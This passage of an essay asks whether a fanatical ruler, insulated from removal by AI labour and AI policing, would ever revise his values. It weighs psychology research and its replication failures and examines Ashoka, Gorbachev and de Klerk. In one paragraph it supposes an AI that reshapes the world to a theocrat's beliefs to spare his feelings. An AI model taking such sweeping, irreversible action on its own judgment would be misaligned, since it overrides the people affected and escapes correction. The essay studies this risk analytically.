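2. An insulated ruler needs nobody's help and bears few costs.
3. Power makes people worse at seeing others' point of view, so he would learn little from the people he harms.
4. A fanatic who reflects on his values will usually keep them.

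The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, but it concerns why people leave movements rather than whether their beliefs change. Terrorists who wrote memoirs seldom left mainly because they had lost faith in the ideology. This could mean that beliefs seldom change without help from other pressures, or only that other pressures usually drove people out before they lost faith. A ruler who can't be pushed out might have more time to lose faith.

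The second premise is true of a fully insulated ruler by definition. A real ruler would probably be only partly insulated, and so would face more pressure than the argument implies.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contains the fullest defence of the fourth premise. It defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. According to the essay, a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, and would then keep his values however long he reflected. This is a reply to some writers on AI who hope that an AI system could serve what a person would want if he knew more and were more like the person he wished to be.

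Its example is the leader of a theocracy who gets control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To change his mind, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. An AI that cared about his feelings might decide to spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

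The example is persuasive about how much revision would hurt, but it is weaker evidence of what he would conclude, because its account of his deepest wishes is based on how he has lived. He spent his life in a theocracy where doubt was dangerous, so his choices do not show what he would think if doubting were safe.

The essay also accepts that "many fanatics are capable of eventual reform". The 89 former white supremacists in Simi's study support this, as all had rejected the ideology. But the remark is about followers, whom the essay describes as often ordinary people looking for meaning, while it describes their leaders as often malignant narcissists. Insulated rulers would be more like the leaders, so the remark gives less reason to expect them to reform.

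An earlier post on the same subject, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, separates fanaticism from "malevolent" traits such as sadism. Some people with these traits would get rid of them if they could, while others see empathy as weakness. The post quotes Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, as seeing no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice once in power. His view is a fair warning against optimism, but it does not show that such people never change.

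### Whether power makes people blind to others

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a 2006 paper by Adam Galinsky and three colleagues. In one experiment, participants drew an E on their own foreheads. Those whom the researchers had made to feel powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them.

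In another study, 42 students wrote about a time when they had power over somebody, or when somebody had power over them. They then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended. The colleague emailed the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had written about having power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm. The difference between the groups was large, at 0.77 standard deviations.

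Ebersole and a large team (2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people and found a difference of 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. They did not repeat the forehead experiment. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2006 study.

The failure may show that power doesn't affect people in this way, or that writing about power for a few minutes doesn't make them feel powerful. Lammers and colleagues found that the writing task's effects on people's confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depended on how easily they recalled having power. In two of the three preregistered studies reported in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, common methods meant to make people feel powerful did not significantly change how powerful they felt.

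Reviews of the wider research disagree. *On power and its corrupting effects* concludes that power reduces empathy and compassion and makes people worse at reading emotions. *Power and Social Information Processing* (Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese) also reports that powerful people tend to see others more negatively, and as means to an end. But it cites a meta-analysis that found no overall link between power and how accurately people judge others' feelings and traits. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined results from 14,871 people and found that temporarily feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others.

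Schmid Mast and her co-authors suggest that people who treat power as a responsibility read others better than people who treat it as an opportunity. A ruler's attitude to his position might therefore matter more than the position itself. But experiments that last a few minutes are a poor guide to decades of unchecked rule. They don't support the third premise well, but they can't rule it out. Even a ruler who understood exactly how his victims felt could think that they deserved it.

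### Three reasons he might revise after all

If a ruler clings to his beliefs partly because he feels threatened, he might become less rigid once nobody can overthrow him. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples, found that people with more power pay less attention to threats and have fewer negative feelings. But they also think less deliberately, and a ruler would need deliberate thought to question a doctrine. In studies reviewed by Schmid Mast and colleagues, people whose high status is under threat pay more attention to negative stereotypes, but people who hold power illegitimately are quicker to notice anger in others. A secure ruler might therefore be less prejudiced but also slower to see that people are angry about what he is doing.

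Research on reminders of death gives little reason to hope that a ruler who expected to live indefinitely would become more open-minded. In a famous line of studies, psychologists reported that reminding people of their own death made them defend their view of the world more strongly, which suggested that people might hold their beliefs less rigidly if that threat were removed. But Lakens (2022) describes a replication with 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories that found almost no effect.

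According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Hitler, Lenin and Mao were all probably fanatics years before they took power. Insecurity in office can't have created their convictions, so there is no particular reason to expect a ruler to give up such convictions once he is secure.

Success might do more to change a ruler's course, because someone who expects paradise is easily disappointed. A ruler with enemies can blame them for whatever goes wrong, but after a complete victory he would have nobody to blame if his subjects were still miserable.

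The Indian emperor Ashoka seems to have had second thoughts after conquering Kalinga, on India's east coast, in about 260 BC. In an inscription he wrote that 100,000 people had been killed there, that he deeply regretted it, and that he now preferred to conquer by moral example. Historians have only his word for his remorse, and he kept Kalinga. But no defeat or revolt had forced him to express regret.

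Other victors have looked for new enemies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns of "purity spirals", in which believers compete to be more extreme and keep widening the definition of an enemy, as in the French Revolution's Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. An insulated ruler would have fewer ambitious followers trying to outdo one another, so purity spirals might be less of a danger for him than for a revolutionary party.

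Honest advice from AI is the most distinctive pressure that might remain. An insulated ruler could discuss his doubts with an AI system in private without anyone thinking him weak. The essay suggests that some fanatics might accept a neutral process of learning if someone presented it as a test that could only prove them right. It also warns that fanatics are good at fitting awkward evidence into what they already believe.

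He might also want honesty on only some subjects. The essay notes that fanatical regimes have often allowed practical thinking in fields such as weapons development while enforcing doctrine everywhere else. A ruler could demand accurate reports about his army and comforting ones about his religion. Honest advice therefore seems more likely to change his methods than his goals. Even that could save many lives if his advisers convinced him that terror was not achieving what he wanted.

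### Gorbachev and de Klerk

Two rulers who changed course while in power offer a partial test. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. He allowed much freer speech, held contested elections in 1989 and gave up the Communist Party's legal monopoly on power in 1990. When communist governments in Eastern Europe began to fall in 1989, he did not send troops to save them. F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989. In February 1990 he lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, and announced that he would free its leader, Nelson Mandela.

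Neither Gorbachev nor de Klerk was about to lose power when he began reforms. No mass movement threatened the Soviet government in 1985. Gorbachev's colleagues could have dismissed him, as Khrushchev's did in 1964, but caution would have protected him from that better than reform. The ANC had no prospect of defeating de Klerk's strong security forces in battle. Reform made both men less secure. Hardliners, including Gorbachev's own defence minister, tried to overthrow him in August 1991, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union had dissolved and he was out of office. De Klerk lost the presidency to Mandela in 1994.

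The Soviet and South African cases therefore suggest that rulers sometimes change course before they are forced to. They are much weaker evidence about a ruler who is safe from both removal and the consequences of his decisions. The Soviet economy was stagnating, the army was fighting an unwinnable war in Afghanistan, and the price of oil roughly halved in 1986. South Africa faced sanctions, foreign banks' refusal to extend its loans, and strikes by the Black workers its economy depended on. De Klerk also needed the support of white voters, nearly 69 per cent of whom backed his negotiations in a 1992 referendum. With AI workers and an AI police force, he would have had much less reason to negotiate.

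De Klerk's timing fits the idea that security makes compromise easier. He and many other white South Africans had feared that an ANC government would be a Soviet ally. The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in late 1989 made such an alliance much less likely, and he presented the collapse as an opportunity. But he still faced heavy pressure at home, so the case suggests only that feeling safer helps a ruler who already has other reasons to change.

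Their beliefs did not change to the same extent. Gorbachev set out to make Soviet socialism work better, and moved closer to Western European social democracy while in office. De Klerk gave up apartheid as a policy, but in 2020 he still denied that it had been a crime against humanity, though he later withdrew the remark. In a video his foundation released after his death in 2021, he apologised for apartheid without qualification. A ruler can therefore end an oppressive system before he fully accepts how wrong it was.

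Both men are also famous because they changed, so their cases cannot show how often rulers reform. Other leaders in trouble at about the same time did not change course. China's sent the army against protesters in June 1989, and North Korea's kept their system through a famine in the 1990s.

Gorbachev's need for information is the part of his story that AI might change most. Soviet officials routinely falsified their reports and played down the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Gorbachev came to see a freer press partly as a way to find out what was happening in his own country. That freedom then let citizens criticise the party itself and helped change what he and they thought was possible. An insulated ruler could get accurate reports from AI systems without letting anyone speak freely.
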